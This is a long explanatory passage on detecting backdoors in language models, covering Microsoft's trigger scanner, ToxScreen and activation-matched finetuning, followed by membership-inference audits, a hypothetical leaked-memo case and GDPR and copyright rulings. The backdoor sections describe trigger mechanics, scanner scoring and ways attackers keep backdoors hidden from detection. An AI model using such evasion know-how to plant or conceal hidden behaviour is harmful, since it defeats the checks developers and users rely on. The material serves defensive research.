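A defender can also watch how quickly the model learns each example. Models generally learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones because the link between a trigger and a fixed response is simple, so after some training, most of the examples with the lowest loss are poisoned.

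This applies the loss test from membership inference to a different problem, and it has a similar weakness. Some clean examples are also easy to predict, so no fixed loss threshold separates clean from poisoned examples exactly, as *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) explains. In each round, the paper's method keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, then trains the model to predict the other half badly. This leaves an even higher proportion of poison among the examples whose loss is still low, and the next round starts from those.

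Poisoned examples are much easier to find once someone has seen the backdoor triggered. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a prompt that causes the unwanted behaviour and traces it back to the training examples most responsible. In a set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, a method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. Methods that compared gradients did poorly, which the paper attributes to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were. Tracing can help a developer clean up after an incident, but it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

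Checking examples one at a time is also limited because clean examples can strengthen the poison. Clarke and colleagues found this effect with their lists of numbers, and also in an image classifier and in language models that learned harmful behaviour.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

A defender without the training data can try to get the model to reproduce some of it. A scanner from Microsoft researchers does this, as described by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training, and it has four steps:

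1. **Draw out memorised text.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, with no question after it, and let the model continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** Group similar outputs and keep the character sequences that appear in at least a third of the largest group. The researchers borrowed this step from biology, where it finds repeated patterns in DNA.
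3. **Rank the fragments.** Cut them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, place each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** Check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to other prompts.

The ranking combines three effects that the researchers had seen in backdoored models. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. When a trigger was present, the tokens of the user's question paid almost no attention to it, as if the model were processing the two separately. A trigger also made the output more predictable, since the model was about to give a set response, and it made the model's normal answer very unlikely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score is

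score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

where entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and divergence is the average log-probability of its normal answer, rescaled for the size of its vocabulary. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The last step puts a candidate phrase before questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. A normal model still answers them differently. If the phrase makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

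### What the scanner shares with membership inference

The scanner and membership tests both depend on the model memorising its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 6,120 outputs from twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each to the most similar example in the fine-tuning data. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples that were matched most often all contained the trigger. Across the models in the study, 42% to 95% of outputs included the trigger.

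But the scanner has to extract the trigger without knowing it, which takes much stronger memorisation than a membership test needs. The test models had memorised plenty for it to extract, because half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the researchers trained them until they stopped improving. For the fixed-output backdoor, about 1,300 examples had the same trigger and response. A model pre-trained on a huge dataset with a few hundred poisoned documents may memorise much less that the scanner can extract.

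### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves, using full fine-tuning or versions of LoRA, and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six in which it produced insecure code.

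The scanner detected 83% of the Llama-3.1-8B models with the fixed-output backdoor. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, detected 77%, and ICLScan, which had to be given the exact output, detected 42%.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, it extracted the trigger but ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above it. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

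The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one phrase about becoming a doctor came close to the threshold in a Llama-2 model. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would raise no false alarms on 13 of them about once in 18 attempts. The researchers tested the clean models only for fixed outputs, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate for insecure code.

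The rate matters a great deal for scanning a public model repository, one of the uses Bullwinkel and colleagues have in mind. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, only about 8% of the models it flags would have a backdoor.

### Near misses that still work

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In a few of the Llama models, the best candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but still set off the backdoor every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers "fuzzy". In the smallest model, Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's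 position in the prompt hardly mattered.

This makes searching easier, but a defender can't rely on it. The Phi-4-mini models responded less often to partial triggers, and in the poisoned Llama model of Souly and colleagues, phrases similar to the trigger activated the backdoor only about 7% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

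The researchers say the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is true of the extraction, but the final test has to look for a particular behaviour. The researchers checked for similar answers to detect a fixed output and used a code-analysis program to detect security flaws, with different ranking weights for each. A backdoor that made a model subtly biased against one company would need another test, which a defender would have to think of first. Microsoft also warns that the scanner can miss some kinds of trigger, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

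### ToxScreen: ranking candidates and finding them

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test collection of about 800 backdoored models, based on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors stopped the model refusing harmful requests or made it classify dangerous prompts as safe. Others made its answers negative, in general or about one named person. The researchers assume that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

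The simplest method was the most successful. For each backdoor, the researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

However, the trigger was in the pool from the start, so the experiment shows that a defender could recognise it, not that they would find it. This matters little for a one-token trigger, because a defender can try the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, which gives about 16 billion possible pairs and 3 × 10^25 sequences of five. The fixed-output trigger in Microsoft's experiments was five tokens long, which explains why the scanner takes its candidates from memorised text.

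The ranking also failed when many other tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Poisoning had made some models easy to jailbreak, meaning many inputs could get past their safety training. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random tokens made the model call a dangerous prompt safe, so the trigger's first place there means little. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

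Hughes and colleagues also tried gradient search, which builds an input piece by piece, using the model's gradients to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. The search found jailbreaks but never a planted trigger, because many inputs can make a model comply and only one is the attacker's trigger.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the input affects the model's use of the weights that produce refusals, then divided the value with a candidate trigger present by the value without it. A planted trigger appears to bypass those weights, which lowers the ratio, while most jailbreaks leave it higher. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. In an accompanying post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan based on this measure recovered 42% of triggers, compared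 with none for gradient search. The comparison favours the scan because it picks from a list of candidates, while gradient search has to build the trigger.

Some backdoors activate whenever a conversation is about a particular person, so there is no trigger phrase to find. A backdoor trained on various ways of referring to one US politician also responded to the names of two others, up to 97% of the time. A defender could find that backdoor without guessing the right name, but might misjudge who the attacker was targeting.

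### One related text in 512 samples

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a backdoored model reveals its poisoned training data when the trigger is a theme. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then had it generate 512 texts without a prompt. The only text related to the backdoor was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

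This test covered only the extraction step of Microsoft's scanner, using samples just 30 tokens long, all from one setting. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. A theme also has no fixed wording, so even a model that leaked many poisoned examples might not repeat a fragment that the scanner could isolate. The result still suggests that extraction works much less well outside the conditions in which Microsoft tested it.

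### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on extraction:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary chatbot prompts.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
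4. Rank the prompts by this difference and have a person examine the top of the list.

The ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. One version of the score adds up, over all layers, one minus the cosine similarity of the two models' activations. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction.)

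The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of general questions about the books ranked first, although none of those questions set off the backdoor. The method can therefore point to the right subject even if the defender never guesses the trigger. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least about seven standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

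These results don't include a false-alarm rate for clean models, because every model in the main comparison had some unusual behaviour. Some group ranks first even in a clean model, and the top 5% of 518 groups is 26 groups, so a person has to judge whether the highest-ranked groups are meaningful. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A trigger that is a random string has no related subjects, so the method can't lead a defender to it. Even so, two models with such triggers differed most from the clean model on requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar harms, which suggested that someone had tampered with their refusals.

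Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the backdoor. But in one version they tested, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st. An attacker might well accept a less reliable backdoor that is harder to find.

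### Whether an unknown backdoor can be found

In the LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. One reason is that models already have many behaviours that depend on a particular input. For example, a model answers in Spanish when the prompt begins by asking it to. This mechanically resembles a backdoor, and only its purpose makes it harmless, so a search for every such behaviour would produce many false alarms. Their other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

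The first reason is a strong objection to automatic verdicts, but a tool that lists strange behaviours for a person to judge could still be useful. The second is nearly true by definition, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not show whether attackers can build backdoors without side effects.

Knowing the attacker's aim may not be enough to find a backdoor's trigger either. On the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to use a model's internal activations to work backwards from a known harmful action to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

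The backdoors in ToxScreen did leave traces. Hughes and colleagues found it hard to recover triggers consistently but easy to tell that something about the models was "weird". A defender only deciding whether to use a model doesn't need the trigger, and unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks is a good reason to reject the model. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, also shifted by as much as 10 percentage points, while scores on other benchmarks barely changed. But the researchers measured these shifts against the same model fine-tuned without poison, and the defender in their scenario doesn't have that clean model.

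A more careful attacker might remove such traces. Hughes and colleagues tried this by training models to match the original model on every input without the trigger. It worked fairly well for backdoors that made answers negative, which succeeded 68% of the time in the models of up to 7 billion parameters. Backdoors that suppressed refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time on average, instead of 39%, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability.

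A defender who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger could also try to damage the backdoor by removing parts of the model. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, which cut the average success of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The same approach did not work on the backdoor for negative answers. Removing 90% of the parts lowered the general knowledge score to the level of guessing but raised the backdoor's success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

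## Checking whether a paywalled or leaked document was used

People have rarely used membership inference on language models outside research. JetBrains gives one example, an audit of whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled books. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested the models on 34 legally obtained books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. The Social Science Research Council (2025), which hosts their AI Disclosures Project, described the audit's target as content that required payment or authorisation to access.

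One of the three, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher and so had a commercial interest in the result. He wrote for O'Reilly Media that reports that Meta had trained its Llama models on LibGen, a database of pirated books, raised the question of whether OpenAI had done the same.

### Picking out the real passage

The audit used a method called DE-COP, which works from a model's answers alone. An outsider can therefore use it on a commercial model that does not reveal its log-probabilities for a supplied text. It has five steps:

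1. Take a passage from a book and have another language model paraphrase it three times.
2. Show the tested model all four versions and ask which one is the original.
3. Repeat the question with the versions in each of the 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.
4. Calculate how often the model picks the original, and average this over the passages from the book.
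5. Compare books published before the model's training cutoff with books published after it.

A model that guessed at random would pick the original in about 6 of the 24 orders. Picking it in 15 would not by itself be evidence of training, because an author's prose may read differently from a machine's paraphrase. The model's success rate on the later books shows how often it picks the original without having trained on the text. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen older book has a higher success rate than a randomly chosen later one.

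The paraphrases need to be good because a model can easily rule out a broken sentence. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) found error messages and half-finished sentences in the datasets released with DE-COP, and paraphrases that ranged from 20% to 250% of the original's length. If these defects are equally common for older and later books, they raise both success rates and mostly cancel out, but they would bias the result if one group had more of them.

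DE-COP is also much weaker on single passages than on whole books, so it is unlikely to help much with a two-page document. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to 600 separate book passages with GPT-3.5 and reported three scores, all between 58 and 63 out of 100.

### What the models recognised

GPT-4o recognised the paywalled text well, with an AUC of 0.82. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did much worse on it and was relatively better at recognising the publisher's free samples. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model, recognised neither.

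Rosenblat and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini partly to control for publication date. It has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o, so the same books fall before and after the cutoff for both models. If the older books were easier only because technical writing had changed over time, they should also have been easier for the smaller model, but they were not.

This control rules out only a difference that a small model would detect. Many other pages discuss the software and methods in the older books, so GPT-4o has learned more about them than it would have about the subjects of later books. That might help it tell an accurate original from a slightly inaccurate paraphrase, even in a book it had never trained on. A better control would be an equally capable model with the same cutoff that is known not to have trained on the books, but no outsider has one.

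### How much the audit can prove

The AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o is based on only 24 of the 34 books, and only 5 of those came out after the model's cutoff. That gives 19 × 5 = 95 comparisons between an older and a later book, and the older book scored higher in about 78 of them. By a standard approximation, sampling error alone would allow a true AUC anywhere from about 0.64 to nearly 1. Pure chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the strength of the effect is very uncertain.

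Two of the books that the study treated as unseen had been available early, so some of their text may have been in the training data. That would make the later books look more familiar and lower the AUC. This error probably weakens the evidence for the study's conclusion rather than exaggerating it, but doubt about two books still matters because the study had so few later books.

The score is also high for a test without a reference model, since such tests barely beat chance in the OLMo 2 experiment of Banaei and colleagues. GPT-4o is far more capable than OLMo 2, and the audit scored whole books, which may explain the higher score. The training data may also have contained several copies of each book. But a difference between older and later books would also raise the score, and the audit cannot fully separate these explanations.

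Even if GPT-4o did train on the passages, the result does not show where OpenAI got them. Rosenblat and colleagues discuss LibGen, quotations on other sites, and passages that users had pasted into ChatGPT as possible sources. In the last two cases, the passages would be in the training data even though OpenAI had never collected the book.

The audit justifies asking OpenAI what it trained on. It does not provide the proof of training that a planted canary can, because nobody knows how often the same method would flag a model that had not trained on the books.

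### An invented case: the leaked memo

In a hypothetical case, a journalist receives a memo said to have leaked from a pump manufacturer's test laboratory. A rival manufacturer sells access to a model it fine-tuned on technical documents, and the journalist suspects that the memo was one of them. The service returns log-probabilities for any text a customer supplies, and the base model is public, so the journalist can run EZ-MIA.

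Before the test, the journalist puts the chance that the memo is genuine and that the rival trained on it at 10%. This is a judgement, based perhaps on the source's record and on how the memo reads. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the true-positive rate *T* divided by the false-positive rate *F*:

odds after a positive result = odds before × *T*/*F*

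The experiments of Ilić and colleagues described earlier provide detection rates. On a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, the test caught about 66% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 66. The odds become 66 to 9, or 88%. A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − *T*)/(1 − *F*) instead, here 0.34/0.99, which lowers the chance to about 4%. Other models give very different answers:

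| Rate taken from | Members caught at 1% false positives | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, WikiText | 66% | 88% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA, XSum | 17.6% | 66% | 8% |
| GPT-2, LoRA, XSum | 1.5% | 14% | 10% |

The test is almost worthless in the last row, where a positive result adds four percentage points and a negative one changes nothing the journalist could act on. The journalist usually doesn't know which row applies, because the rival doesn't have to say how it fine-tuned the model.

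The prior matters as much as the test. If the journalist had started at 1% instead of 10%, a positive result from the strongest test would raise the probability that the document was used to only 40%. Repeating the test does not help, because the same text and models give the same score. A second attack, such as WBC, would add some information, but the two attacks rely on much the same evidence, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the strength of that evidence.

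The 1% false-positive rate also has to hold for documents like this memo. To set the threshold, the journalist needs similar memos that the rival certainly did not use.

### A careful forgery

The calculation assumes that if the claim is false, the rival's model was not trained on anything much like the memo. A careful forger can break this assumption by starting from a real document and changing only the damaging sentence. If the rival trained on the real version, perhaps a bulletin the manufacturer had sent to its customers, most of the forgery will also match the model's training data.

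Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how large this error can be. They took 200 news stories that exist in several versions, as happens when newspapers edit an agency's report, and trained many copies of Pythia-2.8B, some with and some without each version. The versions of each story shared at least half of their five-token sequences.

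A likelihood-ratio attack meant to have a 1% false-positive rate flagged 99.7% of stories that were not in the training data but had a near-copy there. The likelihood ratio of a positive result fell to 1, from about 62, so a positive result no longer changed the odds that a story had been used. The attack wrongly flagged stories without near-copies at about the intended rate, so the near-copies caused the errors. EZ-MIA did somewhat better, but it still flagged 63% of the absent stories with near-copies at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate.

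With one simple threshold for all texts, which is closer to what the journalist could manage, 61% of absent stories with a near-copy were flagged at a nominal rate of 1%. The figure comes from a different model and test than the 66% above, but combining them gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that in one of every ten cases where the claim about the memo is false, the rival had trained on a near-copy. The overall false-positive rate becomes

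0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 61% = 7%

and a positive result raises the chance from 10% to 51% instead of 88%. If half of the false cases involve a near-copy, the result is 19%. If they all do, it is 11%, and the journalist has learned almost nothing. Nobody can estimate this share from past experiments, because the forger decides how closely to follow a real document.

A forgery that shares hardly any wording with the tested text is less dangerous. When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-copies with such paraphrases, the false-positive rate was 10% at a threshold meant to allow 5%. Cleaning the training data did not remove the problem. After they deleted near-copies above a standard similarity limit and trained again, the less similar versions that remained still caused the test to flag more than 90% of the corresponding stories absent from the training data, at the same 5% threshold.

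### Which version the model saw

A language model does retain some evidence of the exact version it trained on. When all the models had trained on a near-copy of a story, Liu and colleagues could still distinguish those that had also trained on the exact story from those that had not, with an AUC of 0.75. But they knew what the near-copies were and could train reference models on them.

Without that knowledge, a test cannot distinguish a model trained on the memo from one trained on another version of it. In an experiment with stories that had eight near-copies each, the false-positive rate was 70% when the reference models had trained on only one of the eight, 19% when they had trained on two, and close to the intended 5% only when they had trained on four. The journalist, who may not know that any other version exists, could not train reference models this way.

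A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues raised theirs until the test flagged only 5% of the stories that were absent from the training data but had near-copies. The test then detected none of the training stories without near-copies, down from 34%.

If the journalist obtains the genuine bulletin, it is more promising to compare the two documents where they differ. Fine-tuning should have raised the probability of the genuine sentence more than that of the forged sentence that replaced it. But one sentence contains few tokens, and both new attacks become unreliable on short texts. One sentence may also be more predictable than the other, and because nobody chose between them at random, the comparison has no known false-alarm rate.

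Liu and colleagues recommend that investigators give no verdict on an exact document when they cannot rule out near-copies. Investigators can still report that the model was trained on the document or something close to it, which the test detected very reliably, with an AUC of 0.98. This might give the journalist a useful lead, but it doesn't show whether the training data included the damaging sentence.

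### How the accused company can answer

A developer can weaken the evidence by paraphrasing disputed texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on either the original texts or paraphrases, then ran membership tests on the originals. On web pages, paraphrasing reduced the share of members that the strongest test caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 18.5% to 3.4%. Removing names, numbers and dates as well reduced it to 1.5%.

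Training on paraphrases did not make the models less useful. Averaged over five sources, a panel of language models scored their answers at 52.8 after training on paraphrases, 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 without fine-tuning. The protection was weaker after full fine-tuning, where attacks still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8.

The 4% in the invented case could therefore be too low. If the rival had paraphrased its documents and the test caught only 3.4% of the originals, a negative result would leave the chance that the document was used at almost 10%. A journalist who assumed a detection rate of 66% would wrongly conclude that the claim was nearly refuted.

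A company can also dispute a positive result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how it might produce a training log that omits the disputed item. For each training step that used the item, the company searches for another batch of its data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and writes that batch into the log instead. An outside expert who repeats the logged steps will get almost the same model.

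The method produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of items in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in CIFAR-10. A valid log shows that other data could have led to nearly the same weights, so the weights alone can't establish whether the company used the item. The log doesn't prove that the company left it out, either. Kong and colleagues also found that the method fails for unusual items, because no other batch can replace them with nearly the same result. They tested small image classifiers, but the same limit would probably help an accuser if a company had trained on one strange memo among thousands of routine documents. Records sealed at the time of training would be harder to falsify than a log produced after an accusation.

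### Genuine, trained on, wrongly obtained

The journalist might want to publish that the rival trained its model on a stolen internal memo. This combines three claims: the memo is genuine, it was in the fine-tuning data, and the rival obtained it wrongly. The membership test directly addresses only the second claim.

A negative result is only weak evidence that the memo is fake, because a genuine memo may never have been in the training data. Suppose the journalist thinks there is a 40% chance that the memo is genuine and, if it is, a 25% chance that the rival trained on it. The chance that both are true is then the 10% used above. A negative result from the strongest test lowers that chance to 4%, but it lowers the chance that the memo is genuine only from 40% to 36%.

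A positive result would raise the chance that the memo is genuine to 92%, but only if the rival could not have trained on a forgery. If the forger had posted the memo online and the rival had collected it, the test would correctly detect that the rival trained on it, even though the memo was fake. The journalist has to authenticate the memo through the supposed author, the original file and its history, or details that can be checked against other records.

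Membership also doesn't show how the rival got the memo. A customer may have passed it on with permission, the manufacturer may have disclosed it in a lawsuit, or an employee may have stolen it. All of these could leave the same trace in the model.

Contracts, download logs, emails and testimony are better evidence than a membership test of how a company obtained a document, and they may also show that the document was in the training data. Ertan and colleagues point out that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about training on books, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour. A membership test is most useful earlier, when an outsider is deciding whether to ask for the records.

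## What a confirmed document means for compliance and competition

A company can lawfully train on a document, so proof that it did so doesn't establish a violation by itself. Under privacy law, it also matters whether the document concerns an identifiable person; under copyright law, whether someone copied a protected work without permission; and under trade-secret law, whether the information was secret and how the company got it.

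### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. A developer who trained on personal data therefore has a strong reason to argue that the finished model is anonymous, because the GDPR would then not apply to the model itself.

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that authorities have to judge each model separately, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data directly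 from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The authority has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost and the technology available.

The EDPB says authorities should ask for evidence before accepting that a model is anonymous, because membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios. It cites several papers discussed earlier, including the one in which Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that ordinary membership tests cannot prove that a model was trained on particular data. It also relies on guidance from 2014, under which a dataset may be considered anonymous if nobody can use it to single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them, and a successful membership test is an inference of this kind.

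However, one successful test does not automatically make a model personal data. The tester already has the record and learns only that it was in the training data. That fact reveals a diagnosis in the example of the model that sets medicine doses, but it reveals very little when the record is a public web page and the training data is a general web crawl.

The requirement to protect every person also means that a low average attack success rate is a poor defence. A model with an AUC of 0.55 could still expose a few unusual records almost with certainty, and the EDPB lists the uniqueness of records as a factor to consider. The EDPB gives no numerical limit, so it is unclear whether a model would be acceptable if a test caught 2% of its members at a 1% false-positive rate. The fully fine-tuned Llama model on which a test caught 89% of members would be very hard to call anonymous if its training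 texts had been medical records.

A failed test is limited evidence too. The EDPB says that good results against known attacks show resistance only to those attacks. An authority may expect more testing of a public model than of one used only by a company's employees, because a public model faces more attackers. Filters on a model's output reduce what people can obtain through queries, but may do nothing to stop someone who has the weights.

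A positive membership test does not show that the company broke the law. The company may have had people's consent, or it may rely on a "legitimate interest", such as developing a chatbot. To rely on a legitimate interest, it has to show that the interest is lawful and real, that it needed the personal data, and that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. The test provides no evidence on any of these points.

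If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the company's measures made the model anonymous, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has attacked the model.

### Erasure requests

People can ask a company to delete their personal data if, for example, they have withdrawn consent or the company used the data unlawfully. The company doesn't need membership inference to answer, since it can search its own training data. Someone who only suspects that a company holds their data can use a separate GDPR right to ask whether it does and where the data came from. A positive membership test might prompt such a request but isn't required.

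Deleting a record from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Whether the company must also act on the model depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. If the company broke the law, the EDPB says an authority can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial deletion is not possible, the authority can order deletion of the whole dataset or the model. Any order must be proportionate to the harm, the amount of data, and the difficulty of complying, and the authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

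One unlawful record in a large base model's training data would therefore probably not justify deleting the model. Deletion is much more likely to be justified for a small model fine-tuned mostly on unlawfully obtained patient files, which would also be cheaper to retrain.

Membership inference can help check whether a deletion worked. Some companies try "unlearning", which changes a model's weights to remove the influence of particular records without retraining from scratch. They can then test whether those records still score higher than similar records they never used. Ordinary further training is a poor substitute for deletion, since most of the trace a document left in OLMo 2 survived post-training.

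The EDPB also suggests measures that go beyond the legal minimum. A company could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object while removal is still easy. It could also let people report personal data the model has memorised and explain how to reproduce it.

These problems can also affect a company that deploys someone else's model. The EDPB expects such a company to check how the developer obtained the personal data and whether a court or authority has found a violation. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use.

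In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The changes would state that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, and make it clearer that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the person. The second change could help a company that cannot link its model to anyone. It would probably help less with membership inference, because the person running the test often already knows whose record it is.

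### Whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of works in its training data.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) gave its reasons in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

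Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, so the court only had to decide whether the models had memorised them. GEMA's lawyers had turned off web search and asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics or chorus of a named song were. The lyrics in the answers were altered but clearly recognisable. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

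OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output. To show this, it gave the chatbot a riddle with 13 tasks whose answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. The court thought this helped GEMA's case, because its lawyers had needed only much simpler prompts.

The court then ruled that memorised lyrics are copies under German law, even though nobody can identify a separate file containing them. It compared the model with an MP3 file, which leaves out part of the original recording, and with a kind of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. It was enough that the model could recognisably reproduce the lyrics by generating probable sequences of tokens. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and held it liable for damages without setting an amount.

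The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. During the trial, Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that it had happened in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. As the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, Getty had to show that the model was both an article and an infringing copy, that Stability had imported it or dealt with it commercially, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was infringing.

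In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the judge noted evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works, probably in the United States. She also found that offering the weights for download counted as importing them. Internal discussions about Getty watermarks would have helped show that Stability knew of any infringement.

The claim failed because the judge found that the model did not store the photographs. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she accepted that training on the works had changed the weights but described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy as soon as it was made, which she called "entirely misconceived".

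### Why the two rulings differ

Much of the difference comes from the evidence. The Munich court had seen recognisable lyrics in the models' answers, while the London judge found that the model before her did not store or reproduce the works. The courts also applied different laws. Still, the rulings describe weights so differently that an appeal court may have to choose between them if someone shows that an image generator can reproduce a photograph.

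A positive membership test would not have been enough in either case. Getty lost despite evidence that Stability had trained on its works. In Munich, GEMA needed the lyrics to appear in the models' answers. Hayes and colleagues could detect hundreds of training texts that their model would almost never have reproduced. Those texts would probably not count as copies under the Munich court's reasoning. But the court said that a copy can exist even if making it visible requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. It did not say how likely a model must be to reproduce a text for the model to contain a copy of it.

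German law may also protect a company whose model was trained on a text but did not memorise it. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the court distinguished between copying works to build a training dataset and the copies that training leaves in the model. The first can fall under an exception for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but the second cannot. Copyright owners can opt out of the exception by reserving their rights.

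Evidence could be a harder question in a later case if the company denies that it trained on the text. LG München I said that experts can then examine the probability the model assigns to its output, which tends to be very high for memorised text. This resembles the loss test, which also flags predictable text that the model wasn't trained on.

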